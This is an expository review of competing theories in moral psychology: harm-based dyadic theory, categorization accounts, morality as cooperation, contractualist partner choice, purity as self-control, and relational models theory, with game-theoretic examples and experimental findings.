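Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto think that Gray and his colleagues state the theory more boldly than they test it. In a post for SPSP, they compared it to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which behaved differently during emissions tests. In 2012 Gray and his colleagues had written that "all morality is understood through the lens of harm", but in their 2015 tests Schein and Gray set out to show that harm is "central" in moral cognition. According to Haidt and his co-authors, this meant in practice that harm was more important, more frequent or easier to bring to mind than other concerns, which a pluralist can accept. They agree that judgments of harm are more common than other moral judgments, certainly in Western cultures, and they also accept dyadic completion. But they reject the step from harm being the most common concern to its being the only one,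 and they add that fairness kept appearing as a separate concern in Schein and Gray's own data.

Gray's group has made claims of different strengths. The 2017 article takes a middle position. It describes the link between harm and wrongness as a statistical relation that may have exceptions, but predicts that these will be "rare, unstable, and maintained only with effortful reasoning". More recently, Gray has written that "every fight about morality comes down to one thing: competing perceptions of harm" (quoted in *Intelligence and Moral Development*). The middle position is the most useful one to debate because it goes further than a pluralist would accept but still allows for a few exceptions.

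Haidt, Graham and Ditto also object that even if conservatives condemn flag burning because they see harm in it, we still need to know why they see harm there and liberals do not. Schein and Gray's partial answer is that people hold different beliefs about the world. In their essay on the SPSP website, they ask readers to imagine two torments, being kept from the person you love and burning forever in a pit of fire. People who believe in hell may think that gay marriage leads to the second, and a researcher can ask them about hell without mentioning marriage. Perceived harm helps explain why a person condemns an act only when there is evidence that the person sees harm, such as an independent belief of this kind, besides the condemnation itself.

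Schein and Gray make the same complaint about moral foundations theory. If "purity" just means a tendency to moralise sex and religion, it is circular to say that someone condemns an unusual sexual practice because of purity.

### Whether any result could refute the theory

Perceived harm can be interpreted broadly. If a critic offers a victimless act as a counterexample, a dyadic theorist can answer that the person judging it perceived damage to a soul, to society or to purity itself. If such an answer is always available, no observation could count against the theory.

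The psychologist Audun Dahl raised a related problem. *Moral Content Is Varied*, a commentary on his work, explains that he wanted to separate a definition, on which "immoral" simply means resulting from perceived harm, from the empirical claim that the acts we already class as immoral always result from perceived harm. Only the empirical claim could turn out false. According to the commentary, Dahl's criticism of the dyadic theory is not quite right. Schein and Gray do have other ways to recognise a moral judgment. People hold moral judgments with more conviction than other judgments, are less willing to compromise on them, and think offenders deserve punishment. A researcher could use these signs to identify moral judgments and only then ask about harm.

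Schein and Gray also derive a separate prediction from each feature of their definition:

| Feature of harm | Prediction | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People perceive it intuitively | Ratings of harm and wrongness agree more closely when people must answer fast | They agree less closely under time pressure |
| It depends on the judge | Participants' own ratings of harm predict their verdicts better than the researcher's labels do | Verdicts follow the labels even when participants see the harm differently |
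| It comes in degrees | Ratings of harm spread along the whole scale | Ratings pile up at "harmless" and "harmful" |
| It has several parts | Changing the intention, causation or suffering changes both perceived harm and condemnation | Condemnation stays the same |

These four predictions make the theory falsifiable, but a pluralist could accept all of them, because they concern what harm is like and not whether anything else plays the same role in moral judgment. Schein and Gray also set a general condition, saying that they would be refuted if intuitive perceptions of harm did not cause intuitive judgments of immorality after controlling for norms and affect. A pluralist could accept that harm passes this test too, since Haidt also expects it to cause such judgments.

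The prediction that exceptions are rare and unstable is more informative. To refute it, researchers would need to find people who sincerely perceive no harm in an act, yet condemn it quickly and keep condemning it without effort. Psychologists have looked for such people using stories about harmless wrongs, acts designed to have no victim that many people still condemn, but the two sides disagree about whether participants believe the stories. Completion makes the search harder. If people begin to see victims as soon as they condemn an act, researchers cannot infer from a later harm rating what those people perceived beforehand. A good test would have to measure or change the perception of harm before people reach a verdict.

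### Categories without a fixed template

One can also agree with Schein and Gray that moral judgment is a kind of categorisation and still reject their template. In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) start from the premises that making a moral judgment means categorising something as morally right, morally wrong or not morally relevant, and that people do this with the same general process they use for any other category. Their third premise is that people make these judgments while pursuing some goal, so the result depends heavily on context.

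McHugh and colleagues think that people learn the category "morally wrong" much as they learn the category of things to pack into a suitcase. Toothbrushes and spare shirts have little in common until someone has to pack, and a frequent traveller gets better at putting the category together. Similarly, each time someone treats an act as wrong, they strengthen the association, and with enough practice the verdict becomes automatic. The category has no defining conditions and not even a permanent best example, although automatic verdicts make it look stable. Context changes which features of a thing stand out. In one experiment, people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading about someone using one when a boat sank than after reading that the ball was well worn.

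On this account, a child first learns that hitting is wrong and that kicking is wrong, and later groups them together as causing harm to people. McHugh and colleagues call the dyadic theory essentialist because it looks for one thing that makes an act moral. This seems a little unfair to Schein and Gray, who describe their template as fuzzy, deny that it gives a strict definition and also rely on general processes of categorisation. But the two sides do disagree about whether the template stays the same across contexts.

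McHugh and colleagues also offer their own explanation of why people struggle to justify their judgment of Julie and Mark in Haidt's story. In their account, people learn that incest is wrong from conversations in which somebody says so, perhaps with disgust, and then changes the subject. They get a lot of practice at judging incest wrong but almost none at explaining why. People have similar trouble outside morality when they try to explain why they would or would not call an imaginary creature a cat. Listeners who cannot justify their judgment of the siblings may therefore be neither using a purity module nor imagining a hidden victim.

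McHugh and colleagues are also monists about mechanism, but their single process has no special connection with harm. Their theory should predict that people condemn an act fastest when they have had the most practice at calling it wrong, while Schein and Gray predict that speed depends on perceived harm. The timed judgments of murder and gossip do not distinguish the two theories, because murder is both more harmful and more consistently condemned. A better test would compare a very harmful act that people seldom discuss with a trivial one that they have heard condemned since childhood. The nonsense verbs are harder for McHugh and colleagues to explain, because nobody has practiced condemning gishing. They could reply that people have had plenty of practice at condemning anyone who makes a little girl cry on purpose.

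## Morality as cooperation, with one function and seven kinds of rule

Schein and Gray, like McHugh and his colleagues, try to explain how a person reaches a moral judgment about an act. Oliver Scott Curry starts instead by asking what moral rules are for. He answers that they solve problems of cooperation, drawing on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose.

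### From games to moral rules

In a zero-sum game, such as poker, one player can win only what another loses. In a non-zero-sum game, both players can gain, and Curry counts behaviour that secures such a shared gain as cooperation. In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) argue that natural selection gave humans instincts for cooperation, since their ancestors had lived in social groups for some 50 million years. People later invented rules and institutions that helped them cooperate better. For Curry, morality is this collection of instincts and inventions, which motivate people to cooperate and which people use to judge each other.

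Biologists and game theorists distinguish several problems of cooperation, so Curry and his colleagues expect a separate moral domain for each. They have identified seven so far, and they leave room for more:

| Domain | Problem | Solution | Predicted rule | Vices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Dividing resources between oneself and relatives who share one's genes | Altruism towards kin | Care for your family | Neglect, incest |
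| Group | Acting together without knowing what the others will do | Coordination through traditions, leaders and badges of membership | Be loyal to your group | Betrayal, treason |
| Reciprocity | Free riders, who take a benefit without paying for it | Helping on condition that others help in return | Return favours | Cheating, ingratitude |
| Heroism | A contest, for the stronger side | Displays of strength | Be brave and generous | Cowardice, miserliness |
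| Deference | A contest, for the weaker side | Displays of submission | Respect your superiors | Disrespect, hubris |
| Fairness | A dispute over something divisible | Division | Share disputed goods fairly | Unfairness, favouritism |
| Property | A dispute over something that someone already holds | Recognition of prior possession | Respect what belongs to others | Theft, trespass |

The family rule comes from the biologist William Hamilton's model of kin selection. A gene for helping relatives can spread if the relative's gain, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, is greater than the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so such a gene spreads if it makes people help a sister when she gains more than twice what they lose.

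The group rule applies when people all want to act together and none gains by staying away, as when hunters can bring down a large animal only if they meet at the same place. Reciprocity applies when somebody would gain by staying away, because the others will do the work and share the meat anyway. People can protect themselves from free riders with a strategy such as tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move.

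The other four domains come from conflicts, in which rivals can cooperate by avoiding a damaging fight. Two stags that size each other up and part both do better than two that fight until one is crippled. A contest ends peacefully only if the stronger side shows its strength and the weaker side gives way. Curry and his colleagues think this explains why people admire both bravery and humility, although the two seem to contradict each other. If the rivals can divide what they are quarrelling over, they can split it according to their bargaining power, which means equal shares when they are equally powerful.

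Curry holds that morality has one function but several kinds of content, which leaves open whether it relies on one psychological mechanism or many. Curry and colleagues say only that different mechanisms may "perhaps" serve the different types of cooperation. They predict that people will treat all seven types as moral, and that someone can endorse one strongly and another weakly, which they test with their own questionnaire. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World*, also predict that no culture will regard any of the seven as bad. Curry's group has checked this prediction against ethnographic records from 60 societies and later from 256.

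### Respect for possession in numbers

The property rule follows from the Hawk-Dove game, a model that the biologist John Maynard Smith used to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. In a human example, two strangers want the same berry patch, which is worth 4. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the patch or suffering an injury worth −6, so each can expect (4 − 6) / 2 = −1. If only one fights, that person gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, they share the patch and get 2 each.

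Now let everyone follow the rule "fight if you are the owner, yield if you are not", where the owner is whoever arrived first. Each person arrives first half the time. Someone who joins this population could follow the rule too, or could ignore it and always do the same thing:

| Strategy | Payoff when first | Payoff when second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Always fight | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
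| Always yield | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Respect for possession is stable once it is common, because nobody can do better by dropping the rule. With a prize worth V and an injury that subtracts C, following the rule averages V/2, always fighting averages (3V − C)/4 and always yielding averages V/4. The rule always beats yielding, and it beats fighting whenever C is greater than V, that is, when the loss from an injury exceeds the value of the prize. If the patch were worth 8 and an injury still subtracted 6, followers of the rule would average 4 and fighters 4.5, so respect for possession would break down.

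The rule also makes people better off. If everyone ignored who came first, the population would settle into fighting two-thirds of the time and earning an average of 0.67. If everyone always yielded, each person would earn 2, but a single fighter would then take 4 at every meeting.

The same arithmetic also supports the opposite rule, under which everyone yields if they came first and fights if they came second. Where everyone else follows this rule, followers again average 2, fighters 1.5 and yielders 1, while someone who respects possession gets only 0.5. The game explains why rivals would settle disputes by a difference both can see, but not why the rule favours owners. A likely reason is that under the opposite rule each new owner would have to give way to the next arrival, so nobody could keep a patch long enough to eat much from it.

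Showing that a behaviour is stable also doesn't show that people will judge it morally good. Curry and his colleagues reason that respect for possession avoids damaging fights, so people will regard it as morally good. That last step doesn't follow from the game, in which owners enforce the rule by fighting and no bystander has to disapprove. People also give no moral credit for some behaviour that avoids a fight. Someone who hands a wallet to a mugger has sensibly deferred to the stronger party, but few of us would call that a duty, or admire the mugger for showing his knife instead of using it. Curry could reply that the mugger is breaking the property rule, but then he has to explain why that rule outranks deference.

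### Moral molecules

Curry's research group, the Morality-as-Cooperation Lab, treats the seven rules as elements that combine into more complex values, called "moral molecules". These combinations may allow seven rules to cover the range of moralities that anthropologists describe. Seven elements form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. Each element is either present or absent, so there are 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations of any size, excluding the empty one.

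Curry and his collaborators proposed a value for each of the 21 pairs, then looked for an example in philosophical and popular writing. They claim to have found one every time:

| | Group | Reciprocity | Heroism | Deference | Fairness | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Family** | Fraternity | Blood revenge | Family pride | Filial piety | Gavelkind | Primogeniture |
| **Group** | | Friendship | Patriotism | Tribute | Diplomacy | Common ownership |
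| **Reciprocity** | | | Honour | Confession | Turn-taking | Restitution |
| **Heroism** | | | | Modesty | Mercy | Munificence |
| **Deference** | | | | | Arbitration | Mendicancy |
| **Fairness** | | | | | | Queuing |

Under gavelkind, an old custom of inheritance, a man's sons divide his property equally. Under primogeniture, another such custom, the first-born child takes it, as if the eldest had claimed it first. Two societies could therefore share all seven elements and still disagree about who should inherit a farm. This is how Curry reconciles universal values with cultural variety. Schein and Gray also build many judgments from a few parts, but their parts are the agents, acts and patients that fill one template, while Curry's are rules that can each apply on their own.

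Much less evidence supports the 99 combinations of three or more elements. Curry and his collaborators offer a few illustrations, such as a fuller kind of filial piety in which grown children defer to their parents and also repay them for their upbringing. They add that people can combine a virtue with a vice, as when sailors in a mutiny are loyal to each other and disrespectful to their captain. If each element can be absent, honoured or violated, there are 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 combinations.

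The search for the 21 pairs was always likely to succeed, because the researchers knew which pair they wanted to illustrate and had many words for good conduct to choose from. Some assignments could easily have been different. Friendship was matched to reciprocity and group, but it might combine reciprocity with family, since close friends often say they are like brothers. A better test would be to give the 21 values to people who have never heard of the theory and ask them to pick the elements that each one combines. Another would be to take a random sample of moral concepts and count how many do not break down into the seven elements. Curry and his collaborators accept that their matching was inexact, and suggest improving it with expert surveys, text mining and experiments.

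*Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict* (van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, 2024) points out that elements can also conflict, as when someone has to choose between helping their family and helping their group. Curry can explain why this feels like a dilemma. But his list does not specify how much weight people give to one loyalty relative to the other, so it cannot predict what they will decide.

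### One contract in place of seven games

Other evolutionary theorists think a single principle lies behind all the rules. They take it from contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that our obligations are the terms people would agree to in a fair contract with each other. But nobody ever made such a contract. In *The Origins of Fairness*, Baumard compares this problem to the one Darwin solved with natural selection, of how living things could look designed without a designer. He proposes that morality evolved in a market where people competed to be chosen as partners.

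In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) explain the evolution of fairness by this kind of partner choice. A hunter who keeps most of the meat soon loses his partners, while one who always accepts the scraps attracts partners but doesn't get enough to eat. Hunters do best by offering terms that benefit both sides, so over many generations selection could favour people who care about such terms.

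André, Debove and colleagues (2022) modeled this idea with two players who must balance their immediate gains from an interaction against its effect on their reputation. At evolutionary equilibrium, the players follow a generalized version of the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. The basic Nash solution is the division that makes the product of the two players' gains as large as possible. If they have 10 to divide and would otherwise get nothing, each gets 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 is larger than 6 × 4 = 24 or the product of any other split. If one player could get 4 elsewhere, only what that player receives above 4 counts as a gain. That player then gets 7 and the other gets 3, for a product of (7 − 4) × 3 = 9. The generalized version can also give one player's gain more weight than the other's.

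Curry treats bargaining as one of seven problems and uses it to explain only fairness. The contractualists also derive the other rules from mutual benefit. On their view, a thief, an ungrateful friend and a deserter have all done the same thing, which is to take too much or give too little in an arrangement that ought to benefit everyone. Baumard uses the same idea to explain why people want punishments to be proportionate to crimes, and rights to duties.

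The contractualists are also closer to monism about mechanism than Curry is. Haidt and his colleagues pair different foundations with different emotions, such as purity with disgust. Fitouchi, André and Baumard argue in *Are There Really So Many Moral Emotions* that only outrage and guilt are moral emotions in the strict sense. On their view, outrage functions to reclaim benefits people are entitled to, and guilt to compensate those they have wronged. Disgust and shame often accompany moral judgments but have other functions.

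The strength of people's values makes it hard to tell whether Curry or the contractualists are right. Curry's prediction that the seven values vary independently rests mainly on people facing different problems of cooperation. A shopkeeper, for example, has more to fear from thieves, and a soldier has more to fear from deserters. But a single mechanism that worked out fair terms for both of them could also make the shopkeeper care more about property and the soldier more about loyalty. A more informative test would be to change the terms of a bargain, for example by giving one side a better alternative, and see whether people's judgments about loyalty, deference and property shift in the same way. The contractualist model is at an early stage, and André still lists the paper among his preprints.

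Both theories have difficulty explaining why it is wrong to be cruel to people who have nothing to offer. An abandoned baby cannot bargain, repay a favour or damage anyone's reputation. Curry's family rule explains why its parents should look after it, but not why it is so plainly wrong for a stranger to find it and walk on. The contractualists could say that people judge the stranger as a potential partner, and would not want to depend on someone so callous. That is plausible, but it makes the baby's suffering matter mainly as evidence about the stranger. Schein and Gray can explain the case much more directly, because the baby is an ideal example of a vulnerable patient. Curry's lab now includes sympathy among the values that its theory has yet to explain.

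### Purity as the hard case

Purity is harder still to explain as cooperation, because a solitary glutton does not seem to be failing to cooperate with anyone. Curry had objected to including purity among Haidt's foundations. He left it off his own list and expected it not to form a distinct domain.

Curry's theory does cover incest, which he classes as a vice against the family because inbreeding harms one's own kin. This gives him a simple explanation of how listeners could condemn Julie and Mark, the siblings in Haidt's story, without believing that anyone would suffer. An aversion that evolved long before contraception might persist even when listeners are told that the siblings used it. But the explanation does not extend to taboo food or masturbation. The lab now lists purity, honesty and liberty alongside sympathy as unexplained on its website, and asks whether there might be "more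 to morality than cooperation".

In *Moral disciplining*, Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2022) see no need to look beyond cooperation. They observe that cooperation is beneficial in the long run, while cheating is often tempting in the moment. Good partners therefore need self-control, and other people have a reason to care whether a partner has it.

According to Fitouchi and his colleagues, this leads people to moralise pleasures that hurt nobody. They condemn drinking and wild dancing because they expect these to stir up impulses that end in violence or adultery. They condemn gluttony and masturbation because they think people who keep indulging their bodily urges lose the self-control to resist cheating. They admire fasting, sobriety and regular prayer because they see these as training in the self-control people need to meet their obligations to others.

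This resembles the dyadic theory, but Fitouchi and his colleagues make the narrower claim that people worry about cheating and other failures of cooperation, rather than about harm to vulnerable beings in general.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 28 commentaries on the theory. One group of commentators agreed that people connect indulgence with weak self-control, but thought that people probably see it as a result as well as a cause. If overeating is only a sign that a man lacks self-control, and not a cause, his neighbours have a reason to avoid him as a partner but gain nothing by making him eat less. Other commentators complained that the theory gives a one-sided picture of pleasure and relies on doubtful evidence of what people commonly believe about it.

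Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2023) replied to the commentators in *The puritanical moral contract*, clarifying the theory and accepting some corrections and extensions. Their central claim is about what people believe, so the complaint about pleasure does not damage it. Even if large dinners never made anyone less honest, people who thought they did would have a reason to disapprove of them.

Fitouchi and Nettle (2025), in *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control*, later tested whether people believe this, in five preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants. Participants judged that people who started to indulge more in sex, food, alcohol or inactivity would become more likely to cheat than people who cut down, and this judgment was statistically associated with expecting them to lose self-control. In another experiment,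 participants imagined a study in which researchers made one group indulge more in bodily pleasures and compared it with a psychologically similar control group. They still expected the indulgent group to become less self-controlled and more likely to cheat. Since the two groups began alike, participants must have thought that these changes were at least partly caused by indulgence, and that indulgence was not just a sign of low self-control.

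The results are less clear about why people would want puritanical rules. Participants thought a village that relaxed its rules on sex, food and alcohol would lose some self-control and cooperation, but they judged the enforcement of puritanical prohibitions even more negatively. Participants who saw more danger in indulgence also condemned it more, but this association does not show which came first. Someone who already disapproves of heavy drinking may be quick to believe that drinkers cheat, just as people in Schein and Gray's theory find victims for acts they have already condemned. To rule this out, researchers would have to change what people believe about self-control and test whether their moral judgments also change.

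Murray, Amaya and Jiménez-Leal, in their commentary *Purity is linked to cooperation but not necessarily through self-control*, accept that purity serves cooperation but doubt that it does so through self-control. A food taboo, for instance, might help people cooperate by showing who belongs to the group, like the badges that solve Curry's coordination problem. It could do this even if nobody wanted to eat the forbidden food.

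Purity may be too mixed a category for any single explanation. Gray and his colleagues point out in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* that psychologists study self-control, religious ritual and the avoidance of disease in separate literatures. In their review, 129 articles, or about 82 percent of the total, described purity in terms of avoiding pathogens, the part least related to temptation. Fitouchi and Nettle claim only that their account covers "some purity violations". It works well for drink, sex and gluttony because many people find these hard to resist, but less well for eating a dead pet, which hardly anyone is tempted to do.

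## Relational models theory and its four kinds of relationship

Curry sorts moral rules by the problems of cooperation they solve, whereas Alan Fiske sorts the relationships in which people cooperate. Fiske explored his theory during fieldwork among the Moose people of Burkina Faso and came to think that people everywhere use four mental schemas to coordinate nearly all their dealings with one another.

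In communal sharing, people treat the members of a group as equivalent and don't keep track of who gives what. In authority ranking, they arrange themselves in a hierarchy, where superiors take precedence but owe protection to those below them. In equality matching, they keep an even balance, for instance by taking turns. In market pricing, they compare things by a rate or proportion, such as a price. This doesn't require money, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory* gives the example of a judge who makes the punishment proportional to the crime.

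### One dinner bill under four models

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe eat out together and the bill comes to 90. Ana's food cost 45, Ben's 30 and Chloe's 15. If they are siblings who practise communal sharing, whoever has money pays, and nobody keeps track of the amount. Under authority ranking, Ana may pay for everyone because she runs the firm where Ben and Chloe work. Under equality matching, they pay 30 each, or Ana pays this time and the others take their turns at the next two dinners. Under market pricing, each pays for their own food.

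To settle the bill, communal sharers need to know only who belongs to the group. People who use authority ranking also need to know who outranks whom. Equality matching requires the size of any imbalance, so that if Ben pays 40 and Chloe pays 20, Chloe can put things right by giving him 10. Market pricing requires ratios, such as the fact that Ana ate three times as much as Chloe. Fiske matched these differences to four scales of measurement that statisticians already used:

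| Relational model | Scale | What the scale records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Nominal | Category | Pass or fail |
| Authority ranking | Ordinal | Order | Small, medium, large |
| Equality matching | Interval | Size of differences | Degrees Celsius |
| Market pricing | Ratio | Differences and ratios, from a true zero | Kelvin |

The last two scales differ because adding the same amount to every share preserves equality but not proportion. If the restaurant adds a charge of 10 per person, the diners pay 40 each under equality matching and are still in balance. Under market pricing they would pay 55, 40 and 25, so Ana would pay only 2.2 times as much as Chloe for three times as much food.

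With each step down the table, fewer changes leave the relationship the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the way matter loses symmetry as it turns from gas to liquid to solid, and raises the possibility that the four models might arise in the brain through similar self-organization. They would then be innate but not adaptations, whereas Haidt and Curry both trace moral instincts to natural selection. This is speculation, and the match between the models and the scales is only an analogy, but the idea gives Fiske a reason other than a survey of customs to expect these four models.

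### Four moral motives

Rai and Fiske (2011), in *Moral Psychology Is Relationship Regulation*, added a moral motive to each model:

| Motive | Relational model | What it asks of people | A typical wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | Communal sharing | Help members who are in need and keep the group intact | Abandoning a brother |
| Hierarchy | Authority ranking | Respect superiors, and guide and protect subordinates | Defying a parent |
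| Equality | Equality matching | Return like for like and give everyone an equal say | Skipping one's turn to cook |
| Proportionality | Market pricing | Match rewards to contributions and punishments to what people deserve | Underpaying a worker |

Rai and Fiske argue that people need these motives because every relationship offers chances to exploit the other person. On their account, an act is wrong when it violates the model people are using for the relationship. In its strongest form, their claim is that no act is right or wrong apart from the relationship in which it occurs. If Chloe leaves the restaurant without paying, her siblings may not mind, and her employer may have expected to pay for her anyway. Housemates who split everything equally would object unless she paid next time. If Ana asks for an itemised bill, her colleagues will think it reasonable, but her mother might be hurt.

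Rai and Fiske apply this to violence too. Their opening case is Zahra al-Azzo, who was kidnapped and raped near her home in Damascus in 2006. After she returned, her older brother stabbed her to death in her sleep, and the family held a large celebration that night. Rai and Fiske explain the killing by the motive of unity. In some communities, people believe that sex outside marriage defiles a woman's whole family, even if she was forced. Other families refuse to marry or eat with her relatives until they remove the shame by killing her. Rai and Fiske think Westerners who care for a rape victim act on the same motive, but believe the damage can be repaired.

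The other motives can also make violence feel like a duty. At his trial for the massacre of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley appealed to hierarchy by saying he had followed orders. After gunmen killed 22 members of an Egyptian clan in 2002, a survivor vowed to kill the same number of the rival clan, which reflects the equality motive. A general who bombs a town because he expects to save more lives than he takes could appeal to proportionality. Rai and Fiske do not ask anyone to condone such acts, but they think opponents of violence will fail if they mistake it for a lapse of self-control.

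These cases are only suggestive, because the killers may also have had selfish reasons. A family shunned by its neighbours has a practical interest in ending the boycott, and a soldier may obey because he fears punishment. Approval from people who had nothing to gain would be better evidence of a moral motive. The honour killing is still hard for Schein and Gray to explain, since the relatives killed the person who had most obviously suffered. Schein and Gray could answer that the relatives saw the family as the victim, but they would need independent evidence of that.

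### Sorting relationships instead of acts

Haidt and Curry both start from kinds of wrong, such as betrayal or theft, but Rai and Fiske's four motives do not correspond to such kinds. A mother who feeds her child acts on unity, and an officer who makes sure his soldiers are fed may act on hierarchy, but a moral foundations theorist would put both under care. Unity also covers much of what Haidt divides among care, loyalty and purity.

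Rai and Fiske treat purity as a concern about the bonds of a group. Members of a close group feel that they share a common substance, so forbidden food or sex can pollute all of them, as when incest defiles a family or adultery defiles a marriage. On this account, listeners condemn Julie and Mark because they are brother and sister.

Starting from relationships also answers part of Beal's objection to lists of values, because a person has to know who somebody is to them before any of the motives applies. But it makes wrongs between strangers harder to explain. Fiske recognises two limiting cases outside his four models: null interactions, in which people take no account of each other, and asocial ones, in which one person uses another as an object. Armed robbery is asocial, so no shared model connects the robber with the victim, yet bystanders condemn the robber. Rai and Fiske could say that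 the bystanders see both people as members of one community, but if the only evidence for this is that they condemn the robbery, the explanation is circular.

Some familiar moral qualities, such as honesty and kindness, also fall outside the four motives. Rai and Fiske describe them as traits that make someone a promising partner in many kinds of relationship. They say that their scientific concept of morality need not match the everyday one, just as the physicist's concept of mass differs from the everyday idea of weight. That is a fair way to build a theory, but it makes counterexamples from ordinary speech weaker evidence against it.

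### How cultures fill in and combine the models

To follow a relational model, people have to learn the details from their culture, such as who belongs to the group, what earns a high rank, and what counts as an equal return. They also have to learn where each model applies, since some cultures organise marriage by authority ranking while others consider that immoral. Fiske calls these socially transmitted prototypes, precedents and principles "preos".

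As with Curry's elements, two societies can share all four models and still disagree about nearly everything. Two people can also disagree while using the same model. If Ben thinks pay should reflect effort and Chloe thinks it should reflect results, both are using market pricing.

People also use several models at once. Roommates may share their music freely, obey whichever of them knows how to fix the sink, split the cost of petrol, and sell each other a bicycle at the market price. Models can also be nested, and the order matters. A judge who hands down a proportionate sentence uses market pricing within authority ranking, because her office gives her the power to weigh the crime. A customer who orders a waiter about uses authority ranking within market pricing, because he is paying for the right to give orders. Nesting has no limit, so the four models can produce indefinitely many arrangements.

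Favre and Sornette (2016), in *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings*, tried to say which arrangements suit which cultures. They combined Fiske's models with a theory that the anthropologist Mary Douglas began, which sorts social settings by how strongly people belong to groups and how far fixed roles bind them. The two dimensions give four settings:

| | Weak roles | Strong roles |
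|---|---|---|
| **Strong groups** | Egalitarianism | Hierarchy |
| **Weak groups** | Individualism | Fatalism |

Earlier researchers had expected each setting to favour particular models, such as equality matching and market pricing among individualists, but their results were mixed. Favre and Sornette argue that people in every setting can use all four models, though not every version of them. This explains the mixed results, but it also makes the framework difficult to test unless researchers specify in advance which versions a setting rules out.

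### A formal argument for four models

Favre and Sornette had already asked why there should be exactly four kinds of relationship. In *A Generic Model of Dyadic Social Relationships* (2015), they imagined two people who can each do X to the other, do Y, or do nothing, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 possible interactions. Leaving aside the case in which neither acts, a relationship can include or omit each of the other eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible relationships, including the one that omits all eight.

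They then sorted these relationships by asking whether the two people do the same thing, whether either does nothing, and whether they can swap roles:

| What happens | Can they swap roles? | Kind of relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Each does the same thing for the other | Makes no difference | Equality matching |
| They exchange different things | Yes | Market pricing |
| They exchange different things | No | Authority ranking |
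| One gives and no particular return is due | Yes | Communal sharing |
| One acts on the other, who does nothing | No | Asocial |
| Neither acts | Makes no difference | Null |

Favre and Sornette prove that these six categories cover all 256 relationships, and that adding more actions to X and Y creates no new category. Since two of the six involve no coordination, they conclude that Fiske's four models are the only ways for two people to coordinate.

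The proof shows that the list is complete given those three questions, but it doesn't show that people's minds draw the same distinctions. The questions leave out amounts, for example, although Fiske defines market pricing by ratios. The table can also classify ordinary purchases oddly. A woman who buys bread every morning and never sells any to the baker has a fixed role, so an observer using the table would class her purchases as authority ranking. Favre and Sornette would reply that she could sell something if she had it, but then the observer has to know what the two people could do as well as what they do.

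### Experiments that change the relationship

Psychologists can test the relational claim by keeping an act the same and changing who does it to whom. *Wrongness in different relationships* (Simpson, Laham and Fiske, 2016) reports three studies that did this with American participants. The studies used siblings to represent communal sharing, a student and a professor for authority ranking, housemates for equality matching, and a customer and a salesperson for market pricing. In a pilot study, 70 to 90 percent of people classified each pair as expected.

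Participants then rated violations of Haidt's five foundations from 1 to 5. In one, Person A makes cruel remarks about Person B's weight, and in another, A eats more than an even share of food that they bought together. Simpson and his colleagues predicted how the relationship would affect each type of violation:

| Prediction | Study 1: 93 people judged every relationship | Study 2: 254 people judged one condition each | Study 3: 97 people judged every relationship, with mostly new acts |
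|---|---|---|---|
| Care violations are worst between siblings | Supported | No difference | Reversed |
| Fairness violations are mildest between siblings | Supported | Unclear | Supported |
| Loyalty violations are worst between siblings | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Disrespect is worst towards a professor | Supported | Not supported | Supported |
| Purity violations are worst between siblings | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |

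The relationship mattered much more when participants could compare several at once. In Study 1, it accounted for 54 percent of the variation in judgments of disloyalty, after adjusting for each participant's general strictness. In Study 2, where each participant saw only one relationship, it accounted for 6 percent. Part of the drop comes from this design, which made it impossible to adjust for general strictness. But people may also exaggerate the differences between relationships when they see them side by side. Simpson and colleagues also suggest that the relationship was less noticeable in Study 2 because participants read about it only once, at the start.

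The results for care are a problem for the strong claim that an act is neither right nor wrong outside a relationship. One group in Study 2 did not know how A and B were related, but it judged the cruel remarks and other care violations about as harshly as the other groups did. These participants may have imagined a relationship. A simpler explanation is that people think cruelty is wrong whoever the victim is. The harms in Study 3 were mostly physical, such as putting a pin on someone's chair, and participants judged them least wrong between siblings.

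Participants consistently judged purity violations worst towards a professor, or towards a professor and a salesperson, and not between siblings. That contradicts the idea that impurity mainly threatens close groups. The result may be partly due to the acts used, which included telling the other person very disgusting jokes. This is also disrespectful, so participants may have condemned the acts as offences against rank or good manners.

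Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, used a different method. They first asked 423 Americans, representative of the country by age, race and gender, what functions 20 common relationships should serve. The main functions were care, hierarchy, reciprocity and mating. A score of 100 meant a relationship definitely should serve a function, and a negative score meant it should not. Romantic partners averaged 92 for care and 95 for mating, while a boss and an employee averaged 85 for hierarchy but only 8 for care.

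A separate group of 1,320 Americans, who heard nothing about these functions, then judged 12 everyday acts, such as walking away from someone who is crying. Each person judged all the acts in one of ten relationships. The first group's expectations predicted these judgments fairly well, explaining 30 percent of the variance on their own. The perceived likelihood of each act explained 8 percent. A model that combined both with how narrowly each act damaged a single function explained 63 percent of the variance in average judgments. Expectations also predicted judgments better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did.

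This is stronger evidence than the studies by Simpson and his colleagues, because the expectations and the judgments came from different people. It also shows that relationships affect judgments even when each participant sees only one. Reciprocity was the exception, because how much of it people expected in a relationship did not predict judgments of unreciprocated favours.

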